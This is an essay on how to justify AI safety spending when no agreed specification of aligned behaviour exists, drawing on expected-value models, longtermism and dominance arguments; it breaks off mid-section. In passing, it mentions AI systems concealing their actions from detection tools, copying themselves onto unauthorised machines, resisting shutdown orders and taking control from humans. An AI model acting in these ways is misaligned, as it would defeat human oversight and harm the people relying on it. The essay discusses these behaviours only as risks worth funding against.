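# Justifying AI safety spending when aligned behaviour is unspecified

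## What does it mean to fund AI safety without a specification of aligned behaviour?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Much of its funding goes to work on alignment, which in the loosest common usage means getting an AI system to act in accordance with human intentions or values. An assistant that books the flight its user asked for, without draining the user's savings to get a better seat, is aligned in this sense. Governments, foundations and AI companies all fund such work without having agreed whose intentions or which values count. How much of this spending makes sense, if any, is partly a question for decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

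The sums are no longer small. In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the funding available through the British government's Alignment Project at over £27 million and defined alignment as making advanced systems "reliably act as we intend them to". The AI Security Institute, which runs the fund, lists three conditions in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*: the system follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects, and stays under human oversight. In July the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to a new nonprofit, Resolution, with $52 million of that dependent on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160M commitment* (2026)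 describes the nonprofit's purpose as aligning AI with the interests of humanity. Humanity AI (2026), a much smaller funder, opened a $10 million call in September for projects in which communities of workers, students, teachers and artists decide how people build, govern and use AI.

Intent, the interests of humanity and the decisions of a community are different standards for alignment. A system that carries out a harmful request follows the requester's intent but fails another standard. The AI Security Institute's three conditions can also conflict, since an operator may intend the side effect.

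### The terms of the decision

A specification is a proposed account of what an aligned AI system must do or avoid, precise enough to rank outcomes. "Never copy yourself onto a machine that nobody has authorised you to use" is a specification because it ranks an outcome without such a copy above an otherwise similar outcome with one. "Be good" is too vague to rank outcomes until someone defines what counts as good.

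An option is something the funder can do, such as paying for a tool that detects AI systems concealing their actions. A state is a way the world may turn out that the funder does not control, such as the next generation of systems concealing its actions or not doing so. An outcome is what an option and a state produce together, such as the tool catching the concealment. The expected value of an option is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a ticket that pays £10 if a fair coin lands heads has an expected value of £5. One option dominates another when it is at least as good in every case considered and better in some. Buying the ticket at a lower price dominates buying it at a higher one, because the buyer ends up with more money however the coin lands.

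The table below applies these terms to the detection tool, using invented numbers for illustration. The control specification counts concealment as a grave failure. The task specification counts only whether the system finishes its users' tasks, which in this example it does either way.

| Specification and option | System conceals (probability 0.2) | System does not conceal (probability 0.8) | Expected value |
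|---|---|---|---|
| Control: pay for the tool | 60 | 99 | 91.2 |
| Control: keep the money | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Task: pay for the tool | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Task: keep the money | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The tool is worth buying under the control specification, but under the task specification keeping the money dominates, whatever the probabilities. The funder has the same beliefs about the world in both cases. Only the values in the cells differ, and evidence about concealment cannot determine them.

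### Why people who say "aligned" mean different things

Something is aligned when it agrees with something else, so a definition of alignment has to name both. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) ask what people want to align, and to what, in each usage of the term, and they find three ideals.

Under task reliability, an AI system is aligned when its locally measurable behaviour matches what its developers intend. A language model is misaligned to the extent that it follows instructions badly or makes up facts, so improving its alignment means improving its performance.

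Social judiciousness concerns whether AI systems, as people actually deploy them, meet a normative standard that comes from outside the developer. By this standard, a system is misaligned if its outputs, in context, create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society. A recommender system built to maximise clicks may do exactly what its developers wanted and still be misaligned, because it feeds addiction or polarisation.

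Takeover avoidance concerns future artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people across most kinds of work. Under this ideal, such a system is aligned if what it optimises for does not involve taking control from humans. These systems would be dangerous because they are competent, whereas under the other two ideals the complaint is often that systems are incompetent. Jha and colleagues infer that some work that serves one ideal sets back another.

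None of the three is yet a specification. Task reliability ranks outcomes only once a developer's intention is specified, and social judiciousness requires someone to specify which trends are undesirable. Takeover avoidance does better at the extremes, since it ranks any world in which humans keep control above one in which they have lost it, but it doesn't rank most of the outcomes in between. Other counts are also possible. Grietzer (2024), in an essay that preceded the conference paper, listed six different problems that people call "the Alignment Problem", including making AI reasoning intelligible to people and protecting human agency. Grietzer objected that anyone who puts one of the six at the centre relies on an unstated theory of how it relates to the rest.

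Jha and colleagues argue that the camps disagree about facts, not only about values. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, they say, so researchers who put another ideal first must find a takeover implausible. This inference is a bit hasty. Someone could think a takeover quite possible and still put present harms first, because she gives distant harms less weight or doubts that money can do much about them. But they are surely right that part of the disagreement is factual, and a funder who treats all of it as a clash of values will overlook the part that evidence could settle.

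In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a narrower definition, under which an AI system is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition covers the system's motive but not its knowledge or skill. A system that buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator prefers them has made a mistake but is still aligned. The definition also leaves working out which goals are right as a separate problem. This is attractive to a funder because it seems to allow spending on alignment without taking a position in ethics. Christiano conceded that "what the operator wants" is unclear and that clarifying it is part of the problem. Critics replied that the definition excludes urgent matters, such as protecting people's values from manipulation, from the field's central task.

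It also leaves open who the operator should be. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, began from the question of "what—or whose—values" AI ought to align with. He separated a technical part of the problem, how to encode values in a system reliably, from a normative part, which values to encode. He then went through six possible targets, each a response to trouble with the one before:

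- Instructions invite literalism, as when King Midas got exactly the golden touch he had asked for.
- Expressed intentions may be misinformed or malicious.
- Revealed preferences, the ones a person's behaviour shows, include addictions and the lowered hopes of people used to deprivation.
- Informed preferences, those a person would have if rational and well informed, can still be preferences for hurting others.
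- Interests do not settle what to do when one person's good conflicts with another's.
- Values can take in rights, fairness and the claims of future people, but then someone has to choose the values.

Gabriel doubts what he calls the simple thesis, that we can solve the technical problem of alignment first and then load whatever values we like. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a numerical reward, fits moral theories that maximise something, such as utilitarianism, more easily than theories built on rights that nobody may trade away. If he is right, a grant for a training method may already favour some specifications over others, even if the funder hopes to leave the choice of values for later.

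### Unknown, disputed and indeterminate criteria

People say that "we don't know what aligned behaviour is" in at least three different situations, and money does a different job in each.

In the simplest case, a correct criterion exists and nobody has found it yet. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, describes the epistemic problem of finding out what people want and what an action will lead to. His example is an AI system that helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction. The help looks harmless, but the same capability becomes dangerous if a pathogen turns up that relies on a closely related interaction. Whether the system should have helped depends on facts that nobody had. Research can reduce this kind of ignorance, but Gabriel points out that any observed behaviour is optimal under many reward functions, so watching people more closely will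 not by itself reveal what they value. Findings can also go out of date, because norms change and, Großmann adds, AI systems may themselves change the preferences by which people later judge them.

The criterion may instead be disputed, with each party holding a definite answer that conflicts with the others'. A forum essay, *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, lists five candidates for the party or standard that AI should serve: individual users, shareholders, the majority, the developers, and objective morality. Shareholders and users could agree on every fact about a recommender system and still want different things from it. More research into the system would not resolve their disagreement, so they need a procedure for settling it.

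Gabriel considers three ways to choose values for AI. The first looks for principles that people already accept for their various reasons, with human rights as the leading candidate. The second, taken from the philosopher John Rawls, asks what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society or their own moral beliefs. The third adds up individual views or puts the matter to a vote. All three have known defects. For example, rights against harm have wide support but give little guidance on which goals to pursue, and theorems going back to Kenneth Arrow show that every rule for combining individual rankings violates some mild condition of reasonableness. Großmann objects that all such proposals shift the difficulty from finding the right values to defining a fair process. They do, but the shift has some value because people who will never agree about outcomes often accept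 the same court or election.

The hardest situation is when there is no determinate fact to find. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) approach it through the puzzle of the heap, from the philosophy of vagueness. If you remove grains of sand from a heap one at a time, at which grain does it stop being a heap? They describe three answers and find each of them in debates about AI.

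Epistemicists hold that a vague term like "heap" has an exact cutoff even if nobody knows it. AI researchers who try to learn human preferences from behaviour similarly assume that a definite preference structure exists, and so treat indeterminate criteria as unknown ones. Ontic incomparabilists hold that even complete knowledge of the universe would not favour one cutoff over another. The AI researchers whom Dobbe and colleagues place in this group believe that human values are irreducibly plural, and they typically respond by refusing a system outright. Semantic indeterminists hold that a term has a definite meaning only as far as a community agrees on one, so Romans and Persians could draw the line for "heap" in different places without disagreeing about the sand. The parallel in AI is the many competing mathematical definitions of fairness.

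The last two views both deny that there is a criterion to discover, but they have different consequences for a funder. If the semantic view is right, a standards body could create a criterion by getting the relevant community to agree on one, and that work could be worth funding. If the incomparabilist is right, the body would be making a choice that the facts did not require, and those on the losing side would lose something real. Dobbe and colleagues think all three views are incomplete, and recommend that developers deliberate with the people a system affects and treat dissent as information. That is sensible advice for designing a particular system, but it is less help to a foundation choosing between two grant applications.

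The foundation's options may be incommensurable, which Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, defines as neither option being better and the two not being equal. The standard test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose a funder cannot rank a grant for preventing takeover against a grant for reducing social harm, and the first team then gains an extra researcher at no cost. If the two grants had been exactly equal, the improved one would now be better, so if the funder still has no preference, they were not equal. Wang stresses that such choices can remain hard even with complete information, but notes that a minority of philosophers think the difficulty always comes from ignorance. *The Specification Trap* (2025) takes the majority view about AI values, following Isaiah Berlin in holding that there is no correct weighting of liberty against equality to discover.

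Even when some options are incomparable, a funder can rule out others. Wang describes a study of liver transplants by Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of allocation policies and recorded total deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance for each. Some policies were dominated, meaning that another policy did at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. Anyone could discard those without deciding how many deaths more equal access is worth. The choice among the rest was a question of value, which the researchers left to the policy community.

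The opposite error is to declare options incomparable too soon. Wang's deliberately absurd example is the choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option offers something the other lacks, so neither dominates, but nobody finds the choice hard. Surveys will not always show whether a funder's options are truly incomparable. As *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out, the preference data that developers use to align AI systems generally come from people who had to pick one of two answers. Those people had no way to report that they found the two answers incomparable.

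### Doubt about the target and doubt about the work

A funder can be sure of the specification but unsure whether the project will succeed. The rule against unauthorised copying, for example, is clear enough, but a team that promises to make a system obey it may fail. Großmann separates this problem from his complaint about undefined targets, and cites proofs by Agarwal that for some architectures no algorithm could decide in every case whether a system satisfies a given alignment property. He adds that these are worst-case results, and that narrow, well-specified objectives remain achievable under restricted conditions. Conversely, a team may be almost certain to reduce how often a model invents facts, while the funder doubts whether that has much to do with alignment.

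A single number that combines doubt about the specification with doubt about the project doesn't show which doubt is greater. Suppose, as an illustration, that a funder gives a specification a 50% chance of being correct and a project a 30% chance of achieving it, and treats the two as independent. The chance that the grant delivers aligned behaviour by the correct standard is then 15%. It would also be 15% if the two figures were swapped, but the funder's position would be quite different. If the specification has only a 30% chance of being correct, work on what people want or ought to want looks more useful. The money might do more for better engineering if the project is the one at 30%.

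The 50% is also harder to interpret than the 30%. If the criterion is merely unknown, the 50% can be an ordinary probability that the specification is correct. If the criterion is disputed, the figure might stand for the share of people who accept the specification, or for the chance that an agreed procedure would select it, but neither is the chance that it is correct. And if there is no fact about which specification is correct, the 50% isn't a probability of anything. The funder can still use it as a weight, but then she has chosen it and owes an explanation to people who would have chosen differently.

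## What is the expected-value case for spending on AI safety?

The usual argument for AI safety spending resembles the argument for fitting sprinklers in a hotel. A fire is unlikely in any given year, but it would do so much damage that even a modest cut in its probability is worth paying for. The argument has four premises:

1. AI development could end in a catastrophe, and the probability is not negligible.
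2. Avoiding that catastrophe is worth an amount V.
3. Spending a sum C on safety lowers its probability by Δp.
4. A funder should choose the option with the highest expected value.

The net value of the spending is then

V × Δp − C

and the funder should spend if the result is positive. To take invented numbers as an illustration, if avoiding the catastrophe is worth £100 billion and a project lowers its probability by a tenth of a percentage point, the project is worth up to £100 million.

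A specification of aligned behaviour affects this formula in three ways. First, it determines which outcomes count as a catastrophe. One funder may count only human extinction, while another also counts a permanent dictatorship in which nobody dies. Second, it affects V, the difference in value between the catastrophe and whatever happens instead. Someone who expects AI to leave most people idle and powerless even if all goes to plan will set V lower than someone who expects abundance. Third, it affects the estimate of how much a given sum reduces the risk, because nobody can tell whether a project has made AI systems safer without some view of what safe behaviour is.

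The formula also assumes that the spending changes only the probability. If safety work delays an AI system that would have cured diseases, C should include that loss as well as the money spent.

### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones quantifies the argument in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), starting from the value of a statistical life. This is the amount people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, scaled up to one life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save an average of one life. US agencies use figures of about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000.

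The model has one representative person, who earns an income, spends an amount x of it on safety and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a period of about ten years, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where u(c) is the benefit of consuming now, V is the benefit of the rest of life for those who survive, and β discounts the future by about 1% a year. At the best choice of x, the last dollar spent on safety does exactly as much good as the last dollar consumed. Jones rearranges that condition into an equation for s, the share of income that should go to safety:

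s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of one year's consumption. For a quick estimate, Jones takes η as 0.01, δ as 1% and v as 180, since a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year. The product is 0.018, so 1.8% of GDP should go to safety.

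The fuller results need an assumption about how the risk responds to money. Jones uses the curve

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

in which δ₀ is the risk with no safety spending, φ is the fraction of it that money could ever remove, and α sets how fast the money works. He fixes α by asking what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if society spent one entire year's GDP on safety, and he calls that fraction ξ. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, and φ and ξ are both one half. A whole year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones reports the following optimal spending for the baseline and for changes to one assumption at a time.

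| Assumption | Optimal spending each year (% of GDP) | Risk that remains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| Value of life $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
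| Twenty years until the risk arrives | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing uniformly from 0% to 2% for the initial risk, 0 to 1 for φ, and 0 to 0.99 for ξ. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. It is zero when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it, so that even the first dollar is better spent on something else.

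Only the last row of the table counts future generations. In the other rows, V covers only the remaining years of people who are already alive, and valuing their lives at $10 million each is enough to produce large numbers. A funder who thinks that nobody is wronged by never being born can therefore still use the argument. To count the future, Jones adds one generation as large as the present one and values each new life at twice the remaining life of an average living American, which triples V.

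Jones assumes that AI development will go ahead. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find a case for very large safety spending, but in some of their scenarios the representative person would rather not develop transformative AI at all.

### The comparison with Covid

Jones cites the Covid pandemic as evidence that a society will pay roughly this much. Covid carried a mortality risk of around 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit deaths, mostly by reducing economic activity. He argues that if many experts put the risk from AI at least as high, a similar effort could be worthwhile. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

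The comparison with Covid has other weaknesses. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that Covid killed identifiable individuals and the costs of fighting it were well defined, whereas it is less clear what an investment against AI risk would consist of. Chevalier (2025) observes in *Existential AI risk* that people who stayed at home also reduced their own risk more than anyone else's. A country that pays to prevent extinction protects every other country as much as itself, so each is tempted to let the others pay.

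Chevalier prefers a comparison with asteroids, which could also kill everyone. By her rough estimate, the United States spent about $3 billion to lower its ten-year risk of a devastating impact by 1.2 in 100,000. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the figure Jones would use over the same horizon. The value may be low because people think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or because voters find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Either way, her calculation shows how much governments do spend, while Jones is asking how much they should. A government that ignores its own valuation of life when it budgets for asteroids may be making a mistake.

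### Does the spending pay for itself?

A more basic problem with Jones's percentages is that the spending exceeds the value of the risk it removes. In the baseline, he values removing all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years comes to 158% of one year's GDP, and it removes only two thirds of that risk.

The cause seems to be that ten years of spending go towards reducing the risk, but the equation compares the value of life with a single year's consumption. If it uses ten years' consumption instead, optimal spending in the baseline falls to zero, and the quick estimate of 1.8% falls to about 0.2%. The initial risk then has to be ten times as high to justify the same spending, so the 8.3% of GDP that Jones gives for a risk of 0.5% would require a risk of 5%.

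A risk of 5% is not outlandish. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, although the questions were not limited to the next decade. So the argument can still hold after the correction, but only if the risk is well above 1% or safety work is more effective than Jones assumes.

A break-even calculation supports the same point without the model. One per cent of US GDP is a little over $310 billion, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. That is roughly $900 for each of about 340 million people. If a life is valued at $10 million, lowering one person's risk of death by 0.009 percentage points, or about 1 in 11,000, is worth $900. The spending therefore breaks even if it reduces the risk of extinction by at least that much, even counting only people in the United States.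 On Jones's baseline curve, however, the first 1% of a year's GDP lowers the risk by only about 0.0035 points, so it would have to be more than two and a half times as effective to break even.

Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That may well be true, but his baseline doesn't establish it.

### Cost-benefit analysis and the long-term future

Carl Shulman and Thornley make a similar case with simpler arithmetic in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Starting from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the combined chance of such a catastrophe from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI at about 1.85% over the next decade, which gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in one.

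Shulman and Thornley then propose a programme that includes vaccine development, monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A cut of that size would save 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, and discount the total by 7% a year for a decade. The benefit still comes to $646 billion. About 80% of it goes to Americans alive today, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if future generations are given no weight.

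But this calculation supports the programme as a whole. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of the cost, and Shulman and Thornley do not say how much of the 0.1-point reduction in risk would come from that work. By their valuation, $10 billion of AI work would have to lower the risk by about 0.0015 points to justify its cost. That is a small reduction, but they give no separate reason to think the AI work would achieve it.

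In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that what matters most about the choices we make now is how they affect the far future, because so many people could live then. They call this view strong longtermism. Their main estimate of the expected number of future people and other sentient beings is 10²⁴, and their most restricted estimate is 10¹⁴. With numbers this large, almost any reduction in the risk of catastrophe has enormous expected value.

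"The Case for Strong Longtermism" assumes at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the coming century. It also assumes that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of such catastrophes. Together, these assumptions imply at least a 1-in-100,000 chance that the money averts a catastrophe. Even on the paper's restricted estimate of the number of future lives, each $100 would then do as much good, in expectation, as saving 100 lives. Malaria bednets, the paper's example of an excellent way to help people now, save about 0.025 lives per $100.

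Counting future people can matter a great deal to a donor comparing causes across the world, but hardly at all to a rich country's government. Suppose that the catastrophe would kill everyone, that $1 billion of spending has a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing it, and that only the 8 billion or so people alive today count. The spending would then save 80,000 lives on average, or 0.008 lives per $100, and a philanthropist choosing between AI safety and bednets would choose bednets. A US government that values its citizens' lives at $10 million each would still fund the AI work, because it would save 3,400 Americans on average, a benefit of $34 billion.

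Shulman and Thornley think governments should not rely on the longtermist argument, because it would also justify policies that voters would reject. If the loss of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, governments should also cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny further reductions in risk, or build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, and that voters could accept it.

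The two arguments also cover different catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill include futures in which an AI system takes control from humans, or an authoritarian leader uses AI to make his rule permanent, even if the population stays large. In Jones's model, a lasting tyranny involves no loss as long as people remain alive and consuming. Lashkari asks about other non-fatal catastrophes, including mass unemployment and the loss of self-realisation through work.

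### Tiny probabilities

Many people who accept expected value in everyday decisions reject it when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes are enormous. In an example from Greaves and MacAskill, you can either save a thousand lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives on average, but if you take it, you will almost certainly save no one and the thousand people will die. Philosophers call the willingness to accept all such gambles fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill consider this objection to fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

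They have two replies. The first, for which they cite work by Beckstead and Thomas, is that avoiding fanaticism has its own problems. Suppose a long series of gambles starts with a certain good outcome, and each gamble after that is very slightly less likely to succeed than the one before but has a far better prize. Anyone who accepts every step ends up preferring the last gamble, with its tiny chance of a vast prize, to the certain good. One way to avoid this is to refuse a step somewhere, which means holding that no improvement in the prize, however large, could make up for a tiny loss of probability. The only other way is to prefer each gamble to the one before it but not prefer the last to the first.

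The second reply is that the probabilities are not so tiny. People wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive, when their risk of dying is about one in a million, and nobody considers this fanatical. The $1 billion for AI safety has a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, which is ten times larger. This reply works for a government, but less well for an individual. A donor who gives $10,000 of that billion, with proportionate effect, has a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference. Greaves and MacAskill admit that the case is less clear at that scale, and only tentatively conclude that their argument stands.

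I give the second reply more weight than the first, at least for public spending, because a government can act on this probability without deciding how to treat arbitrarily small ones.

The objection has little force against Jones's argument. His baseline spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, or 1 in 300, and even the reduction needed to justify spending 1% of GDP is 1 in 11,000. He counts only the lives of people now living, so he can't justify a hopeless project by assuming a larger future population. Under his approach, safety spending can turn out not to be worth it.

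Part of the worry remains, because expected value ignores how likely a programme is to save anyone at all. A road-safety programme that lowers every American's risk of death by 1 in 11,000 will save about 31,000 people, give or take a few hundred, because road deaths are largely independent of each other. Spending that lowers the risk of extinction by the same amount will probably save nobody, but has a small chance of saving everyone. The two programmes have the same expected value. A taxpayer might reasonably prefer the first, though it would be hard to call the second fanatical.

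### The assumed effectiveness

The third premise, that a given sum reduces the risk by a given amount, deserves the most doubt. Jones chooses baseline values for φ and ξ and varies them, rather than estimating them from data. Shulman and Thornley imagine a large set of worlds like ours and claim that their programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand, but this restates their figure of 0.1 percentage points without supporting it. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

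The assumptions also differ widely. The table below converts each into the effect of $1 billion on one American's risk of death, with US GDP at $31 trillion. The figure for Greaves and MacAskill is calculated on the assumption that the catastrophe kills everyone.

| Source | Assumed effect of spending | Cut in risk of death per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline | One year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75% | 1 in 9 million, for the first billion |
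| Shulman and Thornley | $400 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe from all three dangers by 0.1 points | 1 in 730,000, on average |
| Greaves and MacAskill | $1 billion averts 1% of AI catastrophes | 1 in 100,000 |
| Break-even at $10 million per American life | | 1 in 3.4 million |

Greaves and MacAskill assume that a billion dollars reduces risk by about ninety times as much as Jones assumes, although they start from a risk only a tenth as high. As a proportion of the starting risk, their reduction is roughly nine hundred times as large. The break-even point lies between the two assumptions, so whether the spending is worthwhile depends on which one is used. Optimal spending can also change abruptly. With Jones's equation and his other baseline values, it is 7.2% of GDP if spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk, and zero if it would remove less than about 15%. Greaves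 and MacAskill doubt that any plausible imprecision in the probabilities would overturn their conclusion, but they can also count benefits in the far future.

Governments have some evidence that spending can reduce the risk from asteroids. Astronomers can count the large objects they have tracked, and in 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier notes that the technology for reducing AI risk is much less well defined. One difficulty is that people who disagree about aligned behaviour will disagree about what counts as reducing the risk.

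Suppose a programme makes AI systems obey whoever operates them. Using invented numbers, say it lowers the probability of an AI takeover by 0.02 percentage points but raises the probability that a dictator uses obedient AI to hold power permanently by 0.01 points. A funder who counts only takeover as a catastrophe would conclude that the programme reduces the risk by 0.02 points. A funder who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad would put the reduction at 0.01 points. A third, who thinks permanent dictatorship is three times as bad as takeover, would conclude that the programme leaves the world worse off than spending nothing. The three funders can agree on both probabilities and still disagree about whether the programme works.

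In practice, researchers won't have the probabilities that an expected-value calculation needs. Nobody can observe how often civilisations survive the invention of advanced AI, so researchers have to measure something else, such as how often a system disobeys a shutdown order in a test. Whether fewer refusals mean less risk depends on which refusals were wrong. Someone who thinks an aligned system should always submit to its operator will welcome every reduction, while someone who thinks it should resist a tyrant will want to know who gave the order. Jones avoids some of this problem by counting only extinction, which is unambiguous. But to estimate ξ, he would still have to decide which behaviour in today's systems makes extinction more likely.

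## Do rival specifications agree about what to prevent and what to fund?

The three funders in the dictatorship example disagreed about whether the same programme was worth paying for, but none of them wanted an AI takeover. People with very different ideas of how AI should behave may still want to avoid the same things, much as people who disagree about the ideal diet agree about arsenic. If so, a funder might be able to skip the question of what aligned behaviour is. The argument from shared disasters runs as follows:

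1. Every plausible specification ranks certain disasters, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control, below the alternatives.
2. Some safety spending makes those disasters less likely.
3. So this spending improves matters under every plausible specification, and a funder can pay for it without choosing one.

This is a dominance argument, with specifications in place of states of the world. Suppose extinction scores 0 under two specifications, and a prosperous future scores 100 under the first and 40 under the second. A project that moves one percentage point of probability from extinction to prosperity gains 1 point under the first specification and 0.4 under the second, so its value differs but is positive under both.

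The argument works only if the disaster ranks below every alternative. Shifting probability away from the disaster is then an improvement, whichever alternative becomes more likely. If the disaster ranks below only most of the alternatives, a project could shift probability to one of the exceptions and make things worse.

Many writers accept something like the first premise, though they don't always have the same disaster in mind. Jha and colleagues have in mind an AI takeover. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, claims a broad consensus among moral views that preventing vast amounts of future suffering is a priority. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, also treat this as a common interest of many value systems.

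In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) want to drop alignment with human values because it has no well-definable target, and look for guarantees of safety instead. But their guarantees depend on a principle from the philosopher Alan Gewirth, which requires an agent to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being as well as its own. They think any rational agent must accept this principle. Someone who doubts that will see the principle as another specification, and a contestable one.

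Two direct objections to the first premise are that a world without humans in charge might not be so bad and that alignment work could lead to something worse than extinction.

### Would a world run by unaligned AI be worse?

Unlike an asteroid, AI systems that killed everyone might go on to build a civilisation of their own. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett asks whether that civilisation would be worse than a human one and finds that the answer depends on one's moral view.

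He considers three views. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise total well-being, no matter who has it. Species preservationism is the view that humanity's survival is valuable for its own sake. The third view is that people who are alive now, or will be within the next century or so, take priority. Under the last two, alignment work is clearly valuable because aligned systems would have strong reasons to keep humans alive.

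A total utilitarian counts the well-being of AI systems as much as that of humans if the systems are conscious or, on some versions of the view, if they merely have preferences. Alignment work then matters only if aligned systems would bring about more well-being than unaligned ones. Barnett examines two reasons to expect this and finds both weak.

The first objection is that unaligned systems might not be conscious. Barnett replies that consciousness doesn't seem to be rare or hard to produce. Many people think octopuses are conscious, for example, and their last common ancestor with humans was an extremely primitive flatworm. It would also be odd if consciousness depended on whether a system shared human preferences.

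Barnett disputes the second reason, which is that humans, or AI systems that share their values, would be more likely to fill the universe with happy beings. Few people want to do that. Barnett expects people to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families, and most would rather preserve a natural habitat than cover it with data centres full of contented minds. Developers also train AI systems largely on human writing, so even unaligned systems may pick up human ideas about what is valuable. Barnett concludes that alignment work could be good or bad for a total utilitarian, and is plausibly about neutral.

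One critic answers with a toy model in which there are a million possible values and humanity holds a thousand of them in equal measure, including utilitarianism. A system aligned with humanity gives utilitarianism a weight of one in a thousand. An unaligned system that gets its values at random gives it a weight of one in a million on average. A utilitarian should therefore much prefer the aligned system, even though very few humans are utilitarians. The model's weak point is its assumption that unaligned systems get their values at random, since Barnett expects those values to be fairly close to human ones. He also points out that the next generation of humans may not share today's values either. The critic agrees that this is a worry, but expects to have more in common with future humans than with unaligned AI.

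Another critic thinks Barnett focuses on the wrong source of value, because someone who deliberately sets out to create good lives could produce far more well-being than ordinary consumption does as a by-product. If so, what matters is whether humans or AI systems are more likely to include a few such altruists, not how selfish most of them are. A third reply is that humans who keep control could still hand the future to AI systems later, if that turned out to be best. Barnett objects that the people now alive will grow old and die in the meantime.

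These replies give a utilitarian good reasons to prefer human control, but the reasons depend on guesses about the values of systems that nobody has built. Funding work that is neutral under one view and good under the other two is better than leaving the money in the bank, but a funder could also spend it on something else. If alignment work does nothing for total well-being, a programme that cures a few people of malaria is better by a utilitarian's standard, so the specifications already disagree about what to fund.

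A funder could restore the agreement by rejecting total utilitarianism as implausible, since few people hold it and even fewer would accept the replacement of humanity as a worthwhile trade-off. But she would then be choosing among specifications, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Could a near miss be worse than indifference?

In 2016 the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign received an email, apparently from Google, warning that someone had tried to break into his account. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was real. The man who answered meant to type "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and added that the chairman should change his password immediately. That mistake gave hackers access to the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

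On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik uses this story to illustrate what he calls a near miss, in which someone conveys a goal almost correctly and does more damage than if they had not tried. He worries that alignment research could produce near misses on a vast scale, and gives two examples.

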